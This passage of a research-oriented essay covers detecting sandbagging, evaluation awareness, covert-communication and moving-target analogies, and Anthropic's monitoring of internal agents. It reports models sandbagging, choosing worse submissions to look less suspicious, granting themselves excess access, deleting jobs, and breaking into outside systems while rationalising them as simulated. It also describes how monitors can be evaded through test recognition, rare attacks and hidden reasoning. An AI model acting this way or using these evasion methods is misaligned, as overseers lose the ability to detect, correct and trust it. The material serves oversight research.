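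Nobody can write a correct demonstration for some tasks, such as open-ended research or tasks that require an ability no human has. Developers could use reinforcement learning instead, but if the model deliberately fails every attempt, training has no successes to reinforce.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that kept their scores low on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks throughout reinforcement learning, while performing normally on related tasks. Training on example solutions quickly restored the hidden abilities, and monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could detect the resistance. These results support training on example solutions wherever they exist. They also suggest that a score that doesn't rise during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

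### Adding noise

Evaluators can also add random noise to a model's weights, as Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) did in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagger's by disrupting the mechanism that suppresses the score before it destroys the ability itself.

They measured this by an improvement ratio:

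improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise.

In all 17 combinations of model and test, the ratio was higher when the model had been told to underperform than when it answered honestly. The size of the difference varied widely. Phi-3-medium's best score on school science questions was ten times its sandbagging score, compared with a ratio of 1.03 when it answered honestly. In other cases the difference was small, such as 1.18 compared with 1.07. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right about 96% of the time on models it hadn't been trained on.

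In the most realistic case, Mistral Large received a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics, but no instruction to underperform. It solved two thirds of 30 problems. With the right noise, it solved all 30, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

Noise worked much worse on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. They couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Evaluators keep the best of many noisy scores, so even honest models usually have a ratio slightly above 1.

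Prompted sandbagging may be easier to disrupt than trained sandbagging, but this can't be the whole explanation, because two password-locked models in the earlier study improved threefold and fivefold. A model that hides only part of its ability, as Oak did, also has less room to improve. A high ratio is therefore good evidence of hidden ability, but a low ratio is little evidence against it.

### Asking the same question twice

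Lin, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Lies*, suggest rewording each question and comparing the answers. A model that doesn't understand something should get it wrong in much the same way each time, but one that is pretending has to decide how to fail each time, and its decisions may not match. They compare this to an employee who pretends to be bad at a task to avoid getting more work, and whose mistakes vary more than those of a colleague who really struggles.

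The method needs only a model's answers, so testers who can't see inside the model could use it. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found that it caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%, while probes failed in the same study. It is probably the most promising method for these testers.

A model like Cedar might be harder to catch this way. If it has learned to copy a weaker model's answers, it may also copy that model's misunderstandings and so get reworded versions of a question wrong in the same way. Detectors can also do much worse once an adversary responds to them. Soopal and colleagues found that retraining a sandbagging model cut one text-based audit's AUC from 0.978 to 0.560.

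### What trained test models can't show

Researchers built nearly all of these sandbaggers on purpose, so that they would know which models were sandbagging when they tested a detector. It is unclear whether a model that started sandbagging on its own would be easier or harder to catch.

A model that sandbagged without being trained to might be easier to catch than Cedar, the model in the auditing game. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so Cedar didn't have to work out a plan. A model without such training would first have to recognise that it was being tested, then decide which questions to fail and how to make its mistakes believable. It might have to do some of this in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom add that Cedar may have learned to imitate a weaker model as a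 reflex, without understanding that it was sandbagging, even though the probes found signs of deception in its internal activity. Probes and direct questions might work better on a model that knew more clearly what it was doing.

Performance might also be harder to restore in a model that has its own reasons for sandbagging. Password-locked models are easy to unlock with a few demonstrations, but this kind of model could perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and underperform elsewhere. A single successful demonstration, though good evidence about password-locked models, is therefore much weaker evidence about a model that is trying to protect a secret.

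The game was also small. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, every test had clear right answers, and only one team of auditors took part. The result showed that capable auditors can fail badly, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

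## What each side knows about normal behaviour and about the monitor

To look normal, an adversary has to know what the monitor regards as normal. The monitor needs much the same knowledge to spot unusual behaviour, so how much the adversary must hold back to avoid detection depends on which of them knows more. For example, a clerk who used to work in accounts can pad expense claims more safely than a new recruit, and any clerk can do so more safely if the accounts department has only a rough idea of what a taxi ride costs.

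### A warden who is unsure of the noise

The square root law for hidden radio messages assumes a warden who knows exactly how much background noise to expect. In practice, noise changes with temperature, nearby transmitters and calibration errors. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) studies a warden who measures total power but knows only the range in which the noise lies.

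If the warden measures 3% more total power than usual, the noise may have risen, or someone may be transmitting. Listening for longer makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't show how much of the power is noise. The sender can therefore use the same signal power however long the message is, so the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to *n*, the number of channel uses, instead of √*n*.

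Suppose the noise can lie anywhere within one decibel of its usual level, from 21% below to 26% above it. The sender wants the warden's false-positive and miss rates to add up to at least 0.9 on average. The signal can then have 3.7% of the usual noise power, according to the formula of He and colleagues. If the receiver's noise is at the usual level, a million channel uses carry about 26,500 hidden bits. A warden who knew the noise level would limit the sender to about 250 bits, even with a more efficient scheme than the one that carried 100 bits in the earlier example. The 3.7% signal would be unmistakable to that warden because it would raise the total power by about 26 standard deviations.

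Earlier work by Lee and colleagues suggested that the sender could transmit at 46% of the usual noise power in this example. They judged the warden by the worst case, in which the noise is at the level that misleads the warden most. In their later paper, He and colleagues object that a sender can't count on this. If the noise varies at random within its range, a warden with a well-chosen threshold would almost always detect such a strong signal. In their own analysis, lowering the risk of detection also shortens the message. Raising the required sum of the warden's error rates from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it from 26,500 bits to about 2,600.

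A warden can also reduce the uncertainty by measuring the noise while nobody is transmitting. If the noise stays constant, the square root limit then returns. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) shows how a sender can prevent this with the help of a jammer, a transmitter that produces noise. The jammer changes its power at random from one time slot to the next, so measurements from slots when the sender is silent don't reveal the noise level in other slots. The hidden message can then grow in proportion to *n*, even against the best possible detector. The jammer works without information about whether the sender is transmitting. It could even belong to the warden, who might be using it to disrupt other people's communications.

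*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) explains these gains in terms of the distribution of what the warden receives. For a warden who is unsure of the channel, silence produces a mixture of several possible distributions, and a transmission may fit that mixture. A sender who knows the channel's current state can gain in a similar way, because the sender then has more ways to shape what the warden receives.

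The warden's uncertainty about the noise level helps the sender much more than the noise itself. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, studied a faint signal hidden beneath an ordinary public transmission. The warden uses all the information it can get to subtract the public signal, then tests what remains. The subtraction is imperfect and leaves extra noise. If the warden knows how strong this noise is, the square root law still holds, and the hidden message can be longer only by a constant factor. For example, leftover noise half as strong as the noise in the warden's own receiver lets the message be 1.5 times as long, whether *n* is a thousand or a billion.

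### A warden who doesn't know when to listen

A sender may need only a few seconds out of a whole day. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) divides the available time into *T* slots of *n* channel uses each. The sender secretly picks one slot, so the warden has to watch them all.

Watching more slots causes more false alarms unless the warden raises the threshold. With one slot and a false-positive rate of 5%, the warden can sound the alarm when the power is 1.6 standard deviations above average. Keeping the same overall rate requires a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 slots and 5.3 with a million. The higher threshold lets the sender hide a stronger signal.

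Bash and colleagues proved that the length of the hidden message can grow in proportion to √(*n* log *T*), up to the limit of what the channel can carry. This gain is modest, since going from 1,000 slots to a million lengthens the message by only about 40%. A warden who doesn't know when the message is sent is therefore much better off than one who doesn't know the noise level. The receiver doesn't need to know the time in advance unless the number of slots is enormous.

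### A system that keeps changing

An operator can also exploit what the adversary doesn't know. In *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019) first consider an attacker who controls both the commands to a plant and its sensor readings. This attacker can send harmful commands, calculate their effect on the readings, and subtract that effect before the readings reach the monitor. If extra pumping raises the water in a tank by 3 cm, the attacker subtracts 3 cm from the measured level, and the readings keep exactly their normal distribution. Unlike the attacks that rely on an unstable plant, this one also works on a stable plant.

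However, the attacker needs an accurate model. If the tank is narrower than the attacker thinks and the water really rises by 4 cm, the falsified readings will be 1 cm too high. A *moving-target defence* keeps the attacker's model out of date. Griffioen and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks, to which an operator could add a tub that catches their outflow:

1. The operator fits the tub with its own sensors.
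2. The operator keeps changing the tub's length and width at random. A secret number, known to the monitor, determines the sequence of changes.
3. The monitor uses the current dimensions to predict the next readings from the tanks and the tub.
4. An attacker who disturbs the tanks also disturbs the tub. To hide this, the attacker has to falsify the tub's readings without knowing its current dimensions.
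5. The monitor squares its prediction errors, divides them by their normal variance, and adds up the results for the last ten steps. It raises the alarm when this total, the *detection statistic*, passes a threshold.

The tub doesn't affect the tanks, so the operator can leave the original controller unchanged and loses no performance.

Griffioen and colleagues also worked out how small an attacker can make the detection statistic. The best an attacker can do is to report a best guess of the reading that the monitor predicts. For a single sensor, this gives

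expected detection statistic ≥ sum over the window of (attacker's smallest possible squared error in guessing the prediction ÷ normal variance of the prediction error).

With one sensor and ten steps, the statistic averages 10 in normal operation and exceeds 29.6 only 0.1% of the time. If the attacker's guesses have a squared error of at least four times the normal variance, the statistic averages at least 40 under attack, well above a threshold of 29.6. An attacker who could guess every prediction exactly could reduce the statistic to zero. A value of zero would look suspicious, so a well-informed attacker would add some normal-looking error.

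In the simulation, the attacker added a constant 0.3 volts to the pump controls. The lower bound on the statistic was far above the thresholds that give very low false-positive rates. This is encouraging, but the bound applies to the statistic's average, it must be calculated for a particular sequence of attacks, and the simulated plant was small. The defence also fails if the attacker obtains the secret number.

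Another version of the defence switches the plant itself between several modes of operation. The attacker may know all the modes but not which one is in use. Griffioen and colleagues proved that if the modes differ enough, an attacker who falsifies only sensor readings can't push the controller's estimate arbitrarily far off without making the monitor's prediction errors arbitrarily large. This prevents the unlimited hidden damage that is possible when an attacker knows an unstable plant exactly. But changing the plant can make it harder to control, which may reduce its performance.

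How fast to switch modes depends on what the attacker can learn. For a plant described by four quantities, the monitor needs at least eight steps to tell the modes apart. An attacker who studies the readings can use this time to learn how the plant currently behaves, though one who only guesses the mode gains nothing from it. To slow down this learning, Griffioen and colleagues suggest adding sensors that give large, unpredictable readings when the plant is far from its normal state. The monitor can interpret these readings because it has the secret settings. In the simulation, the sensors reduced how much information the attacker could extract.

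### What the adversary knows about the monitor

Suppose the expense software flags any claim padded by more than some limit, and the clerk knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $100. If a flagged claim brings in nothing and has no other consequences, the clerk does best by padding each claim by $50. The software flags this 44% of the time, so the clerk gains about $28 per claim on average. A clerk who knew the limit could pad right up to it and gain $55 on average. Not knowing the limit costs the clerk about half of the gain, and more if a flagged claim leads to dismissal.

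A clerk who sees which claims go through can gradually work out the limit without knowing how the software works. If the employer chose a new limit at random for every claim, earlier verdicts would be useless. Keeping the limit secret therefore works best when the limit keeps changing or when the clerk can't risk many failed attempts.

An adversary who knows a fixed detector's design can often defeat it, as Carlini and Wagner showed with ten detectors of adversarial examples. Keeping the design secret may not help much, since a poisoning attack designed against one outlier detector also got past most of the others that Frederickson and colleagues tried. The moving-target defence is more robust because its design can be public as long as its current settings are secret. Bash and colleagues describe the same principle as good practice for hidden communication, where the warden may know everything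 except the shared key.

The number of attempts also matters for AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its training monitor withstood single attempts at disguise but not repeated attempts with feedback.

### Why developers keep some monitors out of training

Training gives a model an enormous number of attempts with feedback. If developers lower the reward whenever a monitor flags something, training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the flag. The model might stop misbehaving, or it might misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The second outcome doesn't require an intent to deceive, or even awareness that the monitor exists. After training, a low number of alarms could mean either that the model has improved or that the monitor no longer works on it.

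Anthropic therefore doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses during training and deployment, or against its alignment audits, which look for harmful aims and behaviour. It compares these to the *test set* in machine learning, the examples researchers set aside to check whether a model has learned something general. When a monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic's researchers build a separate, simple test that reproduces it. They use this test to compare remedies, and train the model on a third set of examples that differs from both. If the original monitor then raises fewer alarms, the model has probably learned more than how to pass one test.

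Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have, or deleted things to get around obstacles. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, but didn't copy the situations where its staff had seen the behaviour. The new tasks also gave no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward could have taught the model to take the same shortcuts less visibly.

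This approach is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop a remedy for blackmail by its models, and has left some other problems alone because it hasn't studied their causes well enough. The separation is also imperfect, because Anthropic still decides what to change partly based on what its monitors find, so the monitors influence training indirectly. Developers can also break the rule by accident. The error that exposed some of Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward program also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

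### An adversary that knows when it is being watched

An adversary that can tell when someone is watching needs to behave well only then. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of AI agents with the long struggle to analyse malicious software. Analysts run a suspicious program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't do any harm. Many malicious programs look for signs of a sandbox and, if they find them, crash, wait or imitate a harmless program. The same programs attack when they run on a victim's computer. Security researchers call a check for such signs a *red pill*, and an attempt to hide the sandbox a *blue pill*.

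Many sandboxes are virtual machines, which simulate a computer in software, but companies now run much of their ordinary business on virtual machines too. A malicious program that shut down whenever it found a virtual machine would therefore miss many real victims. An adversary has to give up more to be safe when real use closely resembles a test.

An AI agent has many more clues than an ordinary program about whether it is being tested. It can judge whether the request sounds natural, whether the files look as if someone has been using them, and whether its actions seem to have real consequences. Aonzo and colleagues point out that the agent needs to work out only whether it is being tested, and can combine many weak clues to do so. Researchers have built language models that behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when the prompt mentions a particular year. These models show that such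 behaviour is possible and can survive safety training, but not that it arises by itself.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The models read 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

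These scores are well above guessing, but an adversary that relied on such a judgement would still have to be careful. Suppose it misbehaves only when a situation looks sufficiently real, and accepts a 1% chance of misbehaving in any test. If its suspicion scores follow bell curves with equal spread and its mistakes are independent, it can misbehave in this share of real cases:

| Number of tests | AUC of 0.76 | AUC of 0.89 |
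|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

Many varied tests therefore restrict an adversary that wants to misbehave often, but they are much less of a restriction on one that needs only a single severe act, because it can wait for a case that is almost certainly real. Adding tests also helps less if they all share the same telltale signs, because the adversary's mistakes are then not independent.

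The AUC figures depend on how they were measured. A poor choice of questions lowered a model's AUC by up to 0.08. All the judges rated text written by Claude models as more typical of real use than text from GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of authors in the collection affects the results. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and a model that sandbagged would score below its true ability.

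A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signs of test awareness also changed its behaviour on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between tests and real use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

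A good result on a test that an agent can recognise as a test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. A bad result can also mislead, since the agent may misbehave because it believes that nothing in the test is real. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each safety test is when they publish its results.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic, for instance by having the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation, but this doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues found that the original author's influence on the judges persisted even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages.

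Aonzo and colleagues suggest running the same task in several different environments and reporting the worst result. Like a moving-target defence, this makes it harder for an agent to rely on any one sign that it is being tested. They also suggest letting agents use realistic tools while blocking irreversible actions, treating repeated attempts to inspect the environment as a warning sign, and repeating tests at unpredictable times after release. If monitors also watch real work closely, an agent gains little by recognising a test, because it has to stay hidden during both tests and real work.

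## AI agents monitored at work

AI companies use their own agents heavily. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview to write software, generate data and work on safeguards, sometimes on tasks that ran for hours or a whole day. In April, Anthropic listed six ways in which a model with that much access might contribute to a later catastrophe. It might put too little effort into safety research in general, or sabotage one project. It might help future harmful models by planting flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It might copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running on the company's own computers without permission.

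None of this causes harm unless the model tries it and succeeds. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low", but higher than for its earlier models.

### Why the argument rests on stealth

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might manage every task on the six paths if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The case for safety therefore depended on the model losing much of that ability when it had to work unnoticed and succeed without practice.

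Anthropic relied on Mythos Preview's apparently limited ability to avoid detection in two arguments. First, if the model had consistently harmful goals, it would probably have revealed them during testing or everyday use, so the lack of warning signs is evidence that it has no such goals. Second, if it did try to cause harm, the monitors would probably notice. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but both arguments would fail if the model were stealthier than it seemed.

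A stealthy agent has to keep its plans out of its chain of thought, and current models struggle with long calculations they can't write out. But Anthropic hasn't broadly tested which tasks on the six paths a model could do without written reasoning.

The agent also has to keep secrets. A model can remember a code word without any calculation, but it must avoid mentioning the word during hours of other work, even in its chain of thought.

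Finally, a monitored agent has to succeed on its first attempt, provided that someone responds to the first alarm by stopping it. If it could keep trying after each alarm, it would eventually find a weakness to exploit.

### Hidden side tasks

Anthropic used two collections of side tasks to test how well models can hide what they are doing. In SHADE-Arena, each prompt gives the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to do both without looking suspicious. A monitor watches the model work, and the *stealth success rate* is the share of trials in which the model completes the side task unnoticed.

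When the models reasoned at length, this rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. *Covert Capabilities*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives 4% to 5% for Mythos Preview and 0% to 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement may be smaller. In both sources, Mythos Preview failed at least 95% of the time.

The second collection, Minimal-LinuxBench, is private, and Anthropic considers it closer to the model's everyday work. On this collection, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

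A model might score low because it is reluctant to misbehave. Anthropic checked this on SHADE-Arena. Searching for better prompts made no significant difference, and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so reluctance doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

The stealth success rate doesn't distinguish between a model that alerts the monitor and one that doesn't finish the side task. Anthropic also ran its workplace monitor on 69 Minimal-LinuxBench transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed the side task, so the only way left to fail was to be detected. The monitor flagged 93% of them and missed about five. In most of these cases, the model had the engineering skill to do the harmful task but not to hide it.

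### Keeping a password

In another test, Anthropic gave each model a secret password and told the model never to reveal it. A second model then tried to extract the password by questioning the first over a long conversation. Keeping a password secret requires almost no hidden reasoning, so this test measures secret-keeping more directly than the side tasks do.

None of the recent models could reliably keep the password secret. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally badly. In most situations, Mythos Preview did at least as well as the others, but it was more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 when the questioner wrote the beginning of its reply and let it continue.

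A model that can't protect a password would probably also struggle to protect a hidden goal under long questioning. However, the questioner knew there was a password to find, while an auditor doesn't know whether a model has a hidden goal, let alone what it is.

### Picking the moment

Anthropic also told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of staying hidden. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on the Minimal-LinuxBench tasks it attempted. Anthropic suspects that the SHADE-Arena result was either a coincidence or a sign that SHADE-Arena makes it easier to judge the chances of success. Even a 35% success rate would make an attempt very risky for an adversary that had to avoid setting off a single alarm.

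An agent could instead misbehave so rarely that it would probably never do so during testing. To see whether models can act this rarely, Anthropic asked them to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 acted at the target rate when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier, or explained how to generate randomness. Mythos Preview acted too rarely. All the models tended to reconsider when their own procedure called for action, and Mythos Preview rarely went on to act. In more realistic settings, without such help, every model's rate fell to zero. The models could also discuss the decision openly in their reasoning, which a model trying to avoid detection could not do.

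### What the tests may miss

None of the tests involves the actual tasks on the six paths, such as copying a model out of the company, so Anthropic can't confidently predict how well a model would do those tasks. Anthropic also names several weaknesses in how it ran the tests.

The tests may underestimate how well a model could hide a harmful goal it acquired in training, because they always supply the goal in the prompt. A model that has just read a harmful instruction may find it hard not to mention it, but a model that acquired its goal in training would have no such instruction to leak.

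Anthropic also didn't train Mythos Preview on the side tasks, so it can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed. Rewarding the model for getting past a monitor that reads its reasoning could address this, but Anthropic thinks it would make the model unrealistically good at stealth. Anthropic would prefer to train a harmless secret goal into a model and see whether the model reveals it during ordinary work. This would also remove the artificial prompts, which matters because Mythos Preview can probably recognise the side tasks as tests.

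Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely. Scores on the side tasks have risen by plausible amounts from one generation of models to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to match that trend without discussing it in its reasoning. The argument is reasonable, but results from the other tests fit it less well. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on the password and rare-action tests, which surprised Anthropic. In one transcript from a separate test, the model had several submissions that scored unfairly well and chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

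### How the workplace monitor works

Anthropic's main monitor reads the agents' work after they have done it. It has several stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the reasoning and actions of agents that staff use inside the company. It checks most of this work, but not all of it.
2. A set of filters discards the common kinds of false alarm.
3. A summarising tool picks out the most worrying cases that remain.
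4. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and investigate further if necessary.

At first, the model that examined whole conversations gave its verdict immediately. Anthropic later let it reason before deciding, which mostly helped:

| Test | Flagged without reasoning first | Flagged with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena attempts by models that reasoned at length | 94% | 97% |
| Completed side tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
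| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy devised by a human tester | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal work | 0.3% | 1% |

The human tester was a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR's June progress report (2026) describes how the researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

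The human tester had the advantage of thinking in private. Against attacks devised by a model, the monitor scored 14 out of 15, even though the model had received varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period. The side-task results and METR's experience at Anthropic suggest that agents in early 2026 were considerably worse at stealth than at engineering.

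This advantage for the monitor depends partly on secrecy. Anthropic admits that its monitoring has gaps a model could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. Anthropic takes this as a sign that a model would be unlikely to exploit them, but a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have good reason not to name it. METR's researcher found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is less comforting than it first sounds.

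The later stages can also discard real attacks. In April, Anthropic mixed five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's newer figures, by August the filters were cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the true alarms.

### One attack or several

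Anthropic expects a model that attacks at all to attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. It calculates that a model deciding independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack has at most about a 37% chance of attacking exactly once. Otherwise, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

The figure of 63% is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes the cases in which the model never attacks. The question for a monitor is what happens when a model does attack. For a model with many opportunities, the same assumptions give:

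| Average number of attacks | Never attacks | Attacks once | Attacks more than once | Share of attackers that attack only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 3% |

In Anthropic's own example, models make one attack on average, and most of those that attack do so only once. The argument works well only for a model that attacks often. Anthropic also makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks.

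A long campaign demands more of every ability that Anthropic tested than a single act does. The model has to keep the same secret for weeks and hide a lot of reasoning, while a single act may only take one good opportunity and a plausible excuse. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said the model's limited abilities gave strong reassurance about long efforts to cause harm while evading detection, but less about other kinds of harm.

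A monitor that reads transcripts after an agent has acted helps only if someone can still undo the damage. If a reviewer finds a planted software flaw a week later, a programmer can remove it, but if a model has copied itself to an outside computer, the alarm may come too late.

Anthropic therefore also uses preventive measures. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes of model weights takes longer and is easier to notice. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. These measures were designed mainly against human thieves, and thezvi is not convinced that they could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

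### Incidents that nobody was looking for

All this assumes that someone is monitoring the agents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

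The models had been doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Their prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured the exercises wrongly and the models could reach the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

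In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, a break-in in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of records that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, so the break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

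Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and the evidence had been in the logs throughout. In April, the company acknowledged that its workplace monitoring did not cover most evaluations, although it kept records of most of them. Monitoring limits an adversary only if someone looks at the records, and in these exercises a model could have done the same damage without holding back to avoid detection.

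Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an incident at OpenAI in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended after another two and a half hours. Rein, who works at METR, thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that this made the recent incidents much easier to spot. He warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them, and recommends protecting the systems that record and display an agent's work as carefully as any other critical security system.

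A monitor may flag an incident without bringing it to a person's attention. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs at Anthropic. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the later stages prioritized paths that could lead to catastrophe.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Those that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as harmless.

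The model's statements were a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

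Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, but the monitor still missed the attack, as it would have missed a well-disguised one. A chain of thought is useful evidence of what a model is doing, but much weaker evidence of whether the model's excuse is true. A monitor could avoid being misled by checking the excuse against the model's actions and their results.

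When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answers.

In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

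### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of the report's other claims fail.

The August report divides undiscovered severe misalignment into two kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour across many situations, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular ones. Anthropic considers the pervasive kind very unlikely, because a model without strong covert capabilities would have revealed it. If it did exist, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent or limit a catastrophe. Thezvi thinks even this is too optimistic, because misalignment that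 had escaped every test would probably escape the safeguards too.

Context-dependent misalignment is harder to find in advance, because a model may behave well in every situation that testers think of. Anthropic demonstrated this by training a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, but its workplace monitor flagged the harmful behaviour. This is a good reason to monitor real work as well as test models before release.

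Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". In September, it explained that it had done so because it was less certain after the break-ins, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The higher rating seems easier to defend, because Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

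METR's opinion of the evidence also appears to have become less favourable. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

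Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

They agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Those capabilities are growing. According to thezvi, Anthropic tests whether models can find the causes of difficult problems that its staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

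## When monitoring is worth its cost

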